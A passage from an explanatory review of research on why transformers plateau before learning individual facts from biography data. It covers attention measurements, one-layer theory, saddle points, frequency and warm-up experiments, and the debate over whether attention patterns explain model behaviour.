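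Name grouping appears much earlier, within a few hundred steps. Checkpoints at this stage are 125 steps apart, so this is only a few checkpoints into training, when many people in the population have appeared once or not at all. The model can hardly be grouping names to recall facts about those people. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that grouping helps the model predict which template comes next, and that its early appearance may be specific to their data, where, unlike in ordinary text, every sentence contains a full name and one of 25 set phrases.

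The two parts of the circuit therefore develop at different times. When the plateau begins, "field" may already be collecting information from "Nora" and "Idris", but too little of that information reaches the position of "in" to be of much use there.

Finally, Zucchet and colleagues measured how concentrated attention is. They computed the entropy of each attention pattern, which is highest when the weights are spread evenly, and divided it by the maximum for that number of positions. A head that gives 20 positions equal weight scores 1. If it gives one position a weight of 0.7 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 19, it scores about 0.5 (author's arithmetic). Attention starts out nearly uniform and becomes more concentrated during training, with a slight further increase from around the end of the plateau. That increase comes too late to explain what happened during the plateau.

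These measurements are correlational, and they record how strongly a head attends to a name but not what information it copies. They add some detail to the patching experiment, which showed that attention patterns improve but did not show how they change.

### Template words before names

Wang and colleagues reach a similar picture from theory. They analysed a transformer with a single layer and a single attention head, in which the score for a possible answer o is a sum over the tokens s in the sentence:

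score(o) = Σₛ z(s) · y(o,s)

Here y(o,s) measures how strongly token s supports answer o, and z(s) is the attention that token s receives. After training on biographies, "born" would support all 800 cities and none of the majors. "Nora" would support the attributes of the people named Nora.

Training changes a token's associations only when the token appears, so the associations of frequent tokens settle sooner. In 1,000 steps on Zucchet and colleagues' data, each birthplace template appears about 5,000 times, the first name "Nora" appears in about 140 biographies, and Nora Idris Whitfield appears in two (author's arithmetic).

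The second part of the argument links these associations to attention. If one leaves out the softmax, the following quantity stays constant during training for each token:

z(s)² / η_z − Σₒ y(o,s)² / η_y

The two η are the learning rates for attention and for associations. When the associations of "born" grow, the second term grows, so the attention that "born" receives must grow too. Template words like "born" therefore acquire strong associations first and draw most of the attention as they do.

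From this, Wang and colleagues conclude that by the plateau, the knowledge tied to template words has already converged, while the knowledge tied to name tokens has only just begun to move from its starting values. They compare the process to differential centrifugation, which separates the components of a mixture by how fast they settle. The model can't answer correctly until it has learned the slowest tokens, so accuracy stays flat while it learns the faster ones.

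This agrees well with the attention that Zucchet and colleagues measured, and the early neglect of names is more credible because there is evidence for it from two different methods. But Wang and colleagues tested their claim about convergence only indirectly. They took one Pythia-160M checkpoint from the plateau and one from the end of training, had both complete test biographies, and measured how much the answers to each template varied. The plateau checkpoint's answers varied less, which suggests that it relied on the template and mostly ignored the name.

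Any model that ignores names would behave this way, even if its associations for template words were still changing. To test convergence itself, the researchers would have to track the relevant weights or activations through training, and a model with many layers has no single table y to track. The theory also treats each token separately, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot explain how several tokens combine into one concept, such as a person. It predicts that "Nora" and "Whitfield" lag behind "born", but does not explain when the model first distinguishes Nora from Daniel.

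### A plateau in arithmetic

Nobody knows in advance which attention pattern is best for the biographies, but some arithmetic tasks have an obvious best pattern, so researchers can measure a model's progress towards it. Gopalani and Hu (2025) used several such tasks in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, mostly with transformers of one or two layers.

In their main task, the model receives 16 numbers. It has to copy the first and then output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17 (the remainder after division by 17). For example, the inputs 5, 14, 3, 9 would give 5, 2, 0, 12. To compute the third output, the model needs only the second and third inputs. The data are new at every step, so the model cannot succeed by memorising examples.

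The plateau differs from grokking, in which a model first memorises a fixed training set and only much later begins to do well on new examples. Some researchers, including Wang and colleagues, also use "grokking" for plateaus in fact learning.

The loss on the arithmetic task stalls early and then drops suddenly. During the stall, the model has a partial solution that copies the first number correctly but fails on the sums. In multi-digit addition, the partial solution is the leading digit, which is the 0 or 1 from the final carry. When the task is to rearrange a sequence in a given order, the model outputs the right items in the wrong order. Similarly, the biography model on its plateau has the right kind of answer for each sentence but cannot pick out the one that belongs to the person.

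Two further symptoms appear within about 50 steps. The model begins to repeat itself, with each output matching the next about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent in correct answers (author's arithmetic). The model's final internal vectors at different output positions, apart from the first, also become nearly parallel. Gopalani and Hu found that their cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles, rises to about 0.95. Since the model computes its token scores from these vectors, near-identical directions lead to near-identical outputs.

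Neither symptom is present before training. The vectors become parallel only after the attention layer processes them, which suggests that attention is the source. Both symptoms can also appear without repetition in the data. In a task whose correct outputs never contain the same number twice in a row, the model still used only a few distinct numbers early in training, and the similarity of its vectors reached 0.8.

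Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that goes to the positions each output depends on. This share grows from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, more gradually than the loss falls. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely improves, but attention moves noticeably towards the right positions, and the repetition and the similarity of the vectors begin to decline.

### What happens when researchers supply the solution

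Gopalani and Hu then changed the attention weights during training. When they multiplied the weights on the correct positions by 10 from the start, the model learned faster, and the similarity of its vectors peaked at about 0.6 for a negligible time. Multiplying the same weights by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged both the plateau and the repetition.

They also took components from a fully trained model, fixed them in place, and trained the remaining parts from scratch:

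| Components fixed at their final values | Result |
|---|---|
| Token vectors and the attention layer's query and key weights | No significant plateau; similarity of vectors rises to about 0.45 |
| Token vectors and all of the attention layer's weights | No significant plateau, slightly faster learning; similarity rises to about 0.15 |
| Feed-forward layer | Plateau, repetition and near-parallel vectors remain |
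| Token vectors and the final matrix that produces token scores | Plateau, repetition and near-parallel vectors remain |

The first row corresponds most closely to attention patching, because query and key weights determine which tokens a head attends to. The model in that row also received the final token vectors, but the last row shows that these help little without the attention weights. The second row suggests that what the head copies also contributes to the collapse.

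Supplying good attention patterns removes the plateau in both the arithmetic and biography experiments. In the arithmetic experiment, supplying the final feed-forward layer does not remove it, but Zucchet and colleagues did not run this comparison on the biography models, where the result might differ. The feed-forward layer in the arithmetic task performs a general operation, addition modulo 17, which is useless until attention delivers the right two numbers. In the biography models, the feed-forward layers appear to store much of what the model knows about individuals. Supplying them would give a new model many of the facts it is supposed to learn, and it might need only a little attention to the name to start using them.

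### Signs of the same changes in larger models

Gopalani and Hu looked for repetition and near-parallel vectors in models trained on ordinary text. They had early checkpoints of four Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, generate eight tokens in response to each of 100 school science questions. Before training, the average similarity between the final vectors at the eight positions was between 0.4 and 0.65. Within a few steps it rose above 0.9 in all four models, and many answers were a single repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest available checkpoint, and about 0.43 at step 600.

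The collapse also occurs in large models, but very early and briefly. These checks did not measure attention or test facts about people, so they cannot show whether a model like OLMo later goes through a plateau in which it learns to read names.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined attention in models trained on real text. They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten random starting points, on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. For each task, they found the first checkpoint that got a test prompt right. They then inserted its attention patterns into the previous checkpoint, which still got the prompt wrong.

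Patterns from 16 attention heads recovered most of the improvement without further training. The researchers chose these heads because each had raised the probability of the right answer on that same prompt, so the result is probably somewhat inflated. Still, the earlier checkpoint must already have had nearly everything else needed for the improvement.

The same test might well fail for Nora's birthplace. With the right attention patterns, a model can copy a number that is already in the prompt, but "Lima" has to come from the weights, and a model on the plateau has stored little or nothing about her. Zucchet and colleagues had to train their second model with the borrowed patterns before it could recall facts about anyone. For facts about people, better attention seems to make learning possible, whereas in the Pythia tasks it was almost all the model still needed.

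The timing also varied more among the Pythia models than across the five main biography runs, which differed little. The Pythia models acquired the same ability at quite different points in training depending on their starting weights, and some of the smaller ones never did. The difference may be related to the data, since every biography sentence trains recall, while web text only occasionally repeats a number sequence.

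*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how language models work internally, treats the biography result as one of several cases in which internal changes come before a visible gain. It also cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which attention patterns that follow grammatical structure appeared before scores on a grammar test improved. According to the review, existing studies have not shown that numerical results from grokking experiments carry over to large-scale training. The same caution seems right for the biography result, where the order of events is more likely to carry over than the number of steps.

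The table below lists these changes with the kind of evidence for each.

| Change | Where it was seen | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns how common values are, stalls, then learns individuals | Biographies, in transformers of three sizes and a recurrent model (Zucchet and colleagues) | Correlational |
| Attention patterns become better to learn with | Biographies (Zucchet and colleagues) | Interventional |
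| Attention from the answer position to the name falls, then rises | Biographies (Zucchet and colleagues) | Correlational |
| The first layer groups name tokens within a few hundred steps | Biographies (Zucchet and colleagues) | Correlational |
| Attention sharpens further near the end of the plateau | Biographies (Zucchet and colleagues) | Correlational |
| Knowledge tied to template words converges before knowledge tied to name tokens | One-layer theory; answers of Pythia-160M trained on biographies (Wang and colleagues) | Theoretical, with an indirect correlational check |
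| The model solves the easy part of the task first | Arithmetic and sequence tasks (Gopalani and Hu) | Correlational |
| Outputs repeat and internal vectors become nearly parallel | Arithmetic and sequence tasks; early Pythia and OLMo-2 checkpoints (Gopalani and Hu) | Interventional in the main arithmetic task, correlational in the large models |
| Attention moves to the right positions before the loss drops | Arithmetic (Gopalani and Hu) | Correlational for the timing, interventional for the effect on the plateau |
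| New attention patterns bring a new ability | Pythia, on tasks that do not involve facts about people (Baherwani and colleagues) | Interventional |

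## Why does learning stall, and what shortens the plateau?

A model that starts with good attention patterns skips the plateau, but this doesn't explain why those patterns normally take so long to form. Researchers have offered four explanations. Prediction errors may fail to reach what the model stores about a name. Each person may not have appeared often enough in training. Training may be passing near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat. Or progress may be held up by the tokens the model learns most slowly. These explanations overlap, and more than one may be right.

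### Errors that miss the name

When an attention head gives little weight to a name, little of the correction passes back to that name. Zucchet and colleagues propose that this causes the plateau, because until the model attends to the name, its errors mostly adjust what it stores about other tokens.

The one-layer model of Wang and colleagues gives the size of the effect. When token s appears in a training sentence, its support y(o,s) for answer o changes in proportion to z(s), the attention it receives:

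Δy(o,s) = η_y · z(s) · [1(o) − p(o)]

Here η_y is the learning rate, 1(o) is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other answer, and p(o) is the probability the model gave to o. If the right answer, "Lima", had probability 1/800, the bracket is about 1. The token "Whitfield" then gains about 0.6·η_y of support for Lima with attention of 0.6, but only about 0.02·η_y, 30 times less, with attention of 0.02.

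The effect on the prediction differs even more. The same attention weight also scales the stored association when the model makes a prediction, so one update raises Lima's score by z² · η_y. That is 0.36·η_y in the first case and 0.0004·η_y in the second, a 900-fold difference (author's arithmetic).

Most of the correction goes to the template words instead. Nora's biography pushes "born" towards Lima, and Daniel Idris Whitfield's pushes it towards Oslo. Over thousands of people these pushes cancel, leaving only the overall frequency of each city, which the model has already learned by the start of the plateau.

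This explains why the model stores facts slowly until its attention shifts, but not why that shift takes so long. Gopalani and Hu left the same question open for their arithmetic tasks.

### A flat region that training has to leave

The equations of Wang and colleagues suggest an answer. The attention that a token receives changes by

Δz(s) = η_z · Σₒ [1(o) − p(o)] · y(o,s)

Attention to "Whitfield" grows only if the name's stored associations already favour the right answer, and those associations grow only if the name already receives attention. When both are weak, neither can change quickly.

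If both quantities were exactly zero, neither would change, even though a model that used the name would have a lower loss. This is a saddle point, which is level like the top of a mountain pass but slopes down in some directions. Training that starts nearby moves away, but very slowly at first. Each quantity grows in proportion to the other, so both grow exponentially, and going from 0.001 to 0.01 takes as long as going from 0.01 to 0.1. The name's effect on the score is the product of the two, which rises only from a millionth to a hundredth over that whole period, so the graph of the loss looks flat.

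*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) contains a proof of this kind for a related task. In a case with six possible outputs, the loss starts at ln 6 and falls as training approaches a point where the gradient vanishes. Symmetry keeps certain pairs of quantities equal during this approach. The loss can still fall in a direction that makes the members of each pair differ, and training later leaves the point in that direction. The biography model's plateau is similar because the model treats everyone alike and can improve only by telling people apart.

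The saddle point and the misdirected errors are therefore compatible explanations of the plateau. In the one-layer model, weak attention to the name is part of what makes the region around the saddle point flat. Zucchet and colleagues mention a saddle point as a possible cause of the plateau but did not test for one directly.

### A proof that the attribute type comes first

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that a simple transformer goes through a stage in which it uses the attribute type and ignores the person. Each training sequence contains one subject token, such as a country, and one relation token, such as "capital", at random positions among noise tokens. The model has to give the answer for that pair. Each relation has at most D possible answers, and no two relations share an answer.

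They simplified the model heavily to make the proof possible:

- It has a single attention head and no feed-forward layer.
- Attention is linear, which means that the scores serve directly as weights, without the softmax.
- The token vectors are orthogonal, so what the model stores about one token never interferes with another.
- All associations start at the same small positive number α, and all attention scores start at α multiplied by a fixed factor.
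- Training follows gradient flow, an idealisation in which the weights move continuously down the slope of the exact average loss.

The first result is that the loss eventually falls to zero. The second is that there is an early period in which only the weights for relation tokens grow, while those for subject and noise tokens stay below √α. This holds if every subject-relation pair is equally common, α is small enough, there are enough different noise tokens, and S ≥ 8R√(2D), where S is the number of subjects and R the number of relations. At some point in this period, the model's predictions come arbitrarily close to the distribution of answers for the given relation, so a model asked for the capital of France would in effect pick a random capital.

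The order comes from frequency. A given relation appears in one sequence out of R and a given subject in one out of S, so the model receives far more consistent evidence about relations. For the biographies, with six attribute types and 800 cities, the condition would require at least 1,920 people. Counting each of the 74,400 birth dates as a single answer would raise this to about 18,500 (author's arithmetic). The default population of 64,000 is well above both, but the theorem does not strictly apply to the biographies, because names have several tokens and two attribute types share the same cities.

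The stage also appears where the theorem does not guarantee it. Nichani and colleagues trained their model with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers per relation, although the theorem's condition would require 128 subjects (author's arithmetic). The loss still levelled off at ln 8, the value for guessing among the answers to the right relation, before it fell to zero. A softmax attention head with random token vectors behaved similarly.

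The use of the exact average loss matters most for explaining the plateau. Training on this loss is equivalent to seeing every subject at every moment, in the right proportions, so the model stalls even though it has no shortage of observations. A plateau can therefore arise from optimisation alone, but a lack of observations may still contribute when a real model trains on batches of 128 biographies. The theorem also does not establish how long the stage lasts.

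### Beyond orthogonal token vectors

Token vectors can all be orthogonal only if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. The biography model has 32,000 tokens and 512 dimensions, so its token vectors must overlap. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a transformer with random, overlapping vectors and a finite number of training examples. The task is simpler than the one Nichani and colleagues studied. Each sequence contains one informative token, identified by a special marker, and the model must find that token and produce its label.

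Training consists of three gradient steps. The first makes a small change to the stored associations. The second uses these weak associations to adjust attention, and the third stores the associations properly, with the new attention in place. The main theorem says how large the data and the model must be for this to work. Ignoring logarithmic factors, one of its conditions on the number of examples N is

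N ≳ V · L² / (d · √m)

where V is the size of the vocabulary, L the length of the sequence, d the dimension of the token vectors and m the width of the feed-forward layer. In the range where this condition dominates, a sequence twice as long requires four times as many examples, and token vectors with twice as many dimensions halve the requirement. Vural and colleagues found qualitatively similar scaling when they trained the model by ordinary gradient descent until its loss was low.

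The task has no relations, so it cannot produce a stage in which the model relies on the relation alone. Three steps are also too few to show a plateau. The result is still useful because it shows how extra examples help. The theorem compares the signal in the attention update with the noise, and more data reduces the noise. In this model, having too few examples hurts learning by directing attention to the wrong tokens, so "too few observations" and "misdirected errors" might be two descriptions of the same problem.

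### How often must a model meet someone?

In a default run, the model sees about 32 biographies of each person, one every 500 steps on average. From one biography that gives Nora's birthplace as Lima, the model can't tell whether the city is a fixed fact about her or random. It needs a second biography with the same birthplace to learn that the value belongs to her. Zucchet and colleagues offer this as a statistical explanation for the plateau.

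Sampling is random, so a second biography appears earlier for some people than for others. About 26 per cent of the population has appeared at least twice after 500 steps, about 59 per cent after 1,000, and about 91 per cent after 2,000 (author's arithmetic).

A perfect statistician would need far less time. Ten steps contain 1,280 biographies, which would include about a dozen pairs describing the same person (author's arithmetic). If all six attributes matched within every pair, that would be overwhelming evidence that attributes are fixed, and the statistician could then memorise everyone else after one biography each. So the data contain the necessary evidence almost from the start. If the model needs many encounters with each person, this reflects how gradient descent learns, and why it learns that way still needs explaining.

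### What a larger population does

Zucchet and colleagues trained models on populations of 4,000 to 256,000 people and found that the plateau's length grows almost linearly with the number of people. They take this as support for the statistical explanation. If each person must appear in training a certain number of times, doubling the number of people doubles the number of steps needed.

The saddle point also predicts linear growth, so linear growth doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. If a full name is a single token, as subjects are in Nichani and colleagues' work, a person who makes up 1/N of the biographies contributes updates at a rate proportional to 1/N. Attention and associations for that name then grow N times more slowly, and the time needed to leave the flat region is proportional to N (author's calculation from the one-layer equations).

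It is better evidence against the simplest form of the fourth explanation, the slowest-learned token. In this explanation, from Wang and colleagues, progress becomes visible only after the model learns the rarest tokens, which in a biography are the parts of the name.

Zucchet and colleagues drew names from lists of 900 first names, 900 middle names and 1,000 last names. "Nora" therefore appears in about one biography out of 900, whether the population has 4,000 people or 256,000. Single name tokens become less informative as the population grows, but not rarer. About 4 people are called Nora in the small population and about 284 in the large one. In the one-layer equations, this slows learning only in proportion to the square root of the population, or by a factor of 8 for a population 64 times as large (author's calculation). Nearly linear growth is much steeper. The scarce item seems to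 be the combination of names that identifies a person, which the theory of Wang and colleagues does not cover.

### Making some people more common

Zucchet and colleagues also tried populations in which the person ranked i appears with probability proportional to i^(−a). When a = 0, everyone is equally common, as in the default data. Larger values of a give the top-ranked people a larger share. The table shows the expected number of biographies in a default run, calculated for this report.

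| a | Most common person | 1,000th person | 64,000th person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.7 | about 22,900 | about 180 | about 10 |
| 1 | about 176,000 | about 176 | about 3 |

The plateau was shortest when *a* was between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the population size. Above 0.8 it lengthened again, probably because the model overfits to the few people who dominate the data.

A shorter plateau does not always mean that the model knows more in the end. Every person counts equally towards the attribute loss, so late in training the loss depends mostly on the rarest people, who now appear less often. Zucchet and colleagues expected the best value of a to rise when the plateau takes up more of the run, because leaving it early then matters more. Shorter runs and larger populations both raised the best value.

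Zucchet and colleagues saw similar benefits from a simpler scheme in which a group of "celebrities" appears several times as often as everyone else. But in one such run with 128,000 people, 8,000 of them appeared eight times as often as the rest, and after 16,000 steps the model confidently gave the right attribute values for these celebrities but was right only about half the time for the other 120,000, who had appeared about 11 times each (author's arithmetic). Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found that celebrities help a model learn about other people. Zucchet and colleagues think the effect may have been stronger in that work because each non-celebrity had only one biography.

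Unequal frequencies may shorten the plateau because the model learns a general skill, reading names, from common people and then applies it to rare ones. But the plateau could also shorten without this transfer. Even if every person needed a fixed number of encounters and nothing carried over to others, the model would learn the common people sooner, which would bring the average loss below the baseline earlier. A better test would measure how quickly the model learns the people who were not made more common.

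### Starting with fewer people

Zucchet and colleagues ran a similar test with a warm-up, in which the model trains first on a subset of the population and then on everyone equally. They tried subsets of 2,000 to 32,000 people and several durations. The warm-up helped most with large populations. With 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, the best warm-up model reached an attribute accuracy of 94.92 per cent on the full population.

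The warm-up model might simply have learned a smaller population well. To check, the researchers trained a model on only 83,000 people, with no warm-up. It scored 97.72 per cent on them, from which they calculated a score of 63.26 per cent for all 128,000, because the model had never seen the others. The comparison shows only that the warm-up model must have learned many people outside any such smaller group. Each figure comes from a single run.

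The warm-up result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model needs a fixed number of encounters to learn each person. Uniform training would give everyone about 16 biographies. With a warm-up, people outside the initial subset miss the first part of training and get only 8 to 15, depending on how long the warm-up lasts. The model must still have got at least 93 per cent of their attribute values right, even if it made no mistakes on an initial subset of 32,000 people (author's arithmetic). Something it learned from the first group made the others easier to learn.

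Training on a small group of people could teach the model to direct attention to names, which would support the account based on misdirected errors. A small group also helps the model escape a saddle point faster, since each member appears more often. A weaker form of the statistical explanation also remains possible, in which the model needs repeated encounters with some people to learn the general pattern that attributes belong to individuals, and then needs only a few encounters with anyone else.

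The same speed-up appears when later people replace earlier ones in the training data. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on separate groups of people in turn, and each new group was easier to learn until the falling learning rate slowed learning down. They think the likely reason is better attention patterns. Wang and colleagues also found that a trained model learns new people faster than an untrained one, but they point to weights that have already moved away from their small starting values.

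Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, report a similar finding using data that contained no people or sentences. They trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, some far more common than others. Because the sequences were random, none of them helped to predict another. After 40,000 steps they replaced all the sequences with new ones. Accuracy dropped to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model could now memorise some sequences after a single presentation, where memorising meant predicting 90 per cent of the bits correctly.

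The data alone therefore don't determine how many presentations a model needs. Nguyen and colleagues trace part of the change to attention. Models whose attention weights stayed at zero throughout training failed to learn the sequences. In another test, the researchers copied one-layer models at many points in training, froze each copy's attention weights, and trained only its feed-forward layers on unseen sequences. Copies from later in training learned these better, as did copies in which a simple classifier could more easily identify a sequence from the attention output. But the feed-forward layers also started from their trained weights, so attention may not explain all of the improvement.

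Random sequences also lack the distinction between a person and an attribute type, so the model doesn't go through an early stage of learning to rely on the wrong part of the input. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn how to memorise, but it doesn't show that this ends the plateau in the biographies. Zucchet and colleagues mention two other cases in which less variety helps a model past a plateau. Charton and Kempe found that repeated examples help transformers learn arithmetic, and Park and colleagues found that a less diverse set of tasks shortens the plateau, though the resulting models did worse on unfamiliar data.

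### Why a plateau without attention matters

The recurrent model Hawk also goes through a plateau, so the explanation cannot depend entirely on attention. Hawk has no attention weight z(s), so the equations of Wang and colleagues do not apply to it, and neither does the theorem of Nichani and colleagues.

The more general argument about errors still applies to Hawk. To predict "Lima", it has to keep Nora's name in its running summary until it reaches "in". The error at "in" travels back along the same path, so if the summary has lost the name by then, little of the correction reaches what the model stores about her. Zucchet and colleagues cite the Hawk result as evidence that their account holds for other architectures.

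The Hawk result fits other explanations equally well. Each person appears just as rarely in a recurrent model's training data as in a transformer's. A recurrent model must also learn to carry a name forward and to associate it with an attribute value, and neither skill is useful without the other, which is enough to create a saddle point. The result does rule out explanations that depend on some peculiarity of attention, such as the softmax.

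### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The attention patching experiment comes closest to isolating misdirected errors, but its borrowed patterns may contain information about the people. A cleaner version would take the patterns from a model trained on a different population. Zucchet and colleagues came closer to this by borrowing patterns from the model that had trained on separate groups in turn. They found that good patterns formed early because this model had started with fewer people, but they reported the final loss and not the length of the plateau.

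The table gives the predictions for this experiment and two others, assuming that each explanation is the whole story.

| Experiment | Misdirected errors | Too few encounters per person | Saddle point | Slowest name token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow attention patterns from a model trained on other people | Plateau disappears | Plateau remains | Plateau disappears | Plateau shortens but may remain |
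| Make batches four times as large, with the same learning rate | About the same number of steps | About a quarter of the steps | About the same number of steps | About the same number of steps |
| Use fewer different names for the same number of people | Plateau not shorter | Plateau not shorter | Plateau not shorter | Plateau shorter |

The second experiment works because a larger batch shows the model more biographies per update. If the model is still on the plateau because it has seen too few biographies, it should leave after the same number of biographies. If it is crossing a flat region of the loss, it should need about the same number of updates, since averaging over more biographies makes each update less noisy but not larger. Zucchet and colleagues varied the batch size, but they tuned the learning rate for each setting. Their optimizer also rescales every update using the size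 of recent ones, which would make the comparison less clear, so plain gradient descent would be a better choice.

None of the three experiments distinguishes misdirected errors from a saddle point. Doing so would require measuring the loss around the model's weights at checkpoints from the plateau. Near a saddle point, the gradient should be close to zero while the loss curves downwards in at least one direction, and moving the weights a short way in that direction should end the plateau early. If the gradient instead stays sizeable but mostly changes weights tied to the template words, the model is not at a saddle point, and misdirected errors would be the better description.

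## What can attention patterns reveal about stored facts?

Most of what researchers know about what happens inside the biography models during the plateau comes from attention patterns, which are easy to record at every checkpoint. A pattern is only half of what an attention head computes, and researchers have disagreed since 2019 about how much it explains, even though it seems to show directly which words matter.

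### The half that the pattern leaves out

Written in full, a head's output at position i is

output(i) = Σⱼ a(i,j) · W_O W_V x(j)

Here x(j) is the vector at position j when it enters the layer, W_V x(j) is the value vector v(j), and W_O is the head's final matrix. The attention pattern consists only of the weights a(i,j). The rest of the formula is the content, and the pattern doesn't record its size or direction.

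Suppose Nora's sentence follows another one, so a full stop comes just before her name. Suppose also that one head at "in" attends to three tokens. To keep the example simple, the content has only two entries. The first raises the score of "Lima", and the second raises the score of "Oslo".

| Token | Attention weight | Content (Lima, Oslo) | Weight × content |
|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.80 | (0.02, 0.01) | (0.016, 0.008) |
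| "field" | 0.15 | (6, 1) | (0.900, 0.150) |
| "born" | 0.05 | (2, 2) | (0.100, 0.100) |
| Sum | 1.00 | | (1.016, 0.258) |

Most of the push towards "Lima" (89 per cent) comes from "field", which has an attention weight of only 0.15. The full stop gets four-fifths of the attention but supplies less than 2 per cent of the push.

The weight on the full stop still has an effect, because the weights must sum to one and any weight there leaves less for the other tokens. If a researcher blocks the full stop before the softmax, as in the knockout experiments of Geva and colleagues, "field" gets 0.75 and "born" 0.25, and the push towards Lima rises from about 1 to 5. Blocking a token can therefore change the model's answer even if the head copied almost nothing from it. This may partly explain why blocking the first token of a prompt had such large effects in GPT-style models.

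Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found cases of this in BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. Many of BERT's heads give a large share of their attention to the separator tokens that mark the end of each passage. Clark and colleagues had already found that changing these weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of the content vectors in 992 Wikipedia extracts. For separators, larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary words there was almost no such relation (−0.06).

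They also found that rarer words in BERT's training text tended to have longer content vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while attention weight hardly depended on frequency (0.06). Names are rare words, so if the same holds in models that predict the next token, attention patterns understate how much a name contributes to the heads' output compared with a word like "was". BERT reads text in both directions and is small by current standards, so the figures may not apply to current models.

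Their remedy is to measure the length of weight times content instead of the weight alone. In a German-to-English translation model, this showed more accurately which German word corresponded to which English one. Length is also an incomplete description. In the example above, the content of "born" is fairly long, but it raises Lima and Oslo equally, so it doesn't help choose between them.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

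The wider dispute began with older networks. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with an attention layer on top, in tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. People often highlighted the words with the highest attention weights and presented them as the reason for the network's prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that if this were right, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

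Neither held reliably. On a large set of film reviews, the weights had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with how sensitive the verdict was to each word, and about 0.3 with the effect of leaving each word out. The researchers then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the verdict almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was". The network's verdict was equally negative with both.

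One exception in Jain and Wallace's results looks more like factual recall. When the task was to detect diabetes from hospital records, scrambling the attention weights changed the model's prediction for patients who had the disease. They suggest that the evidence in these records was concentrated in a few words. A biography sentence is an extreme case, since only the name indicates whose birthplace to give, so moving attention away from the name should affect the model's answer.

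The proposed explanation for the weak correlations is that the recurrent network had already mixed in information from the surrounding words before the attention layer read a position. In a simpler network without this mixing, the correlation between attention and sensitivity rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Transformers also mix information between positions, so a head that attends to "was" may be retrieving information about Nora that an earlier layer copied there.

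Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a network learns its attention weights together with everything else, so replacing them by hand, separately for each review, breaks the connection under study. They also pointed out that alternative weights are easy to find when a network reduces a whole film review, which averages 179 words in the data, to a single number. Finding a second explanation also doesn't make the first one false. Some of the tasks could not test the claim because learning the weights made little difference to performance. On one set of news articles, a network with equal weights on every word scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 for one with learned weights.

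One of their experiments is an early relative of attention patching. They took the attention weights of a trained recurrent network, fixed them in a simpler network that processes each word in isolation, and trained the simpler network. On the diabetes task, these were the F1 scores:

| Attention weights in the simpler network | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 |
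| Borrowed from the trained recurrent network | 0.753 |
| Borrowed from a network trained to make the same predictions with very different attention | 0.503 |

The last row matters most to the dispute because it shows that two networks can make the same predictions while the attention of one is much more useful to learn from. This didn't hold for a task about anaemia, where the deliberately different weights worked as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter also confirmed that such alternative weights exist for several tasks, and they advise against treating attention as the only true explanation of a decision.

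Later work has not produced a general verdict. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that input words should be ranked by importance with saliency methods, which are designed for that purpose. These methods, many of which rely on gradients, have problems of their own. *ICE* (2026) tests attention-based and gradient-based rankings in several language models and counts a ranking as misleading if its win rate is below 50 per cent. Attention's win rate ranged from 44.0 per cent for GPT-2 on film reviews to 86.4 per cent for a Llama 3.2 model on a test of logical inference between sentences. In tests that deleted words from English text, almost a third of the combinations of model, dataset and method were misleading, and most of these used gradients.

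*Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, considered the debate unlikely to end soon, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes it as contested. The 2026 paper also notes that most of the earlier studies used classifiers, which are quite different from models that generate text. For studying factual recall, the tests from the early dispute are therefore more useful than its conclusions.

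### What a pattern shows about one person

Suppose the last-layer heads at "in" give Nora's name a total attention weight of 0.05 at the start of the plateau and 0.6 at the end. The answer position has begun to read from her name, and the saved checkpoints show roughly when. The attribute loss could not have revealed this change because it stayed flat throughout the plateau.

An attention pattern does not show what information the heads read. Two training runs could be identical except that Lima and Oslo are swapped everywhere, both in the text and in the initial weights tied to those two tokens. The second run is then the first with two labels exchanged, so both models have the same attention pattern on "Nora Idris Whitfield was born in" at every step of training. After training, however, one model answers "Lima" and the other "Oslo". If Nora was born in Lima, the second answer is wrong,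 but the attention pattern cannot be used to tell which model gives it.

The pattern also doesn't show which weights hold her birthplace. A head computes its pattern with its query and key matrices, so the pattern could be the same whether "Lima" comes from the head's own W_V and W_O or from an earlier feed-forward layer. The pattern may even remain after the model has lost the fact. When Zucchet and colleagues trained finished models on new people, attention patterns changed very little while recall of the original people collapsed.

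### Limits of the biography measurements

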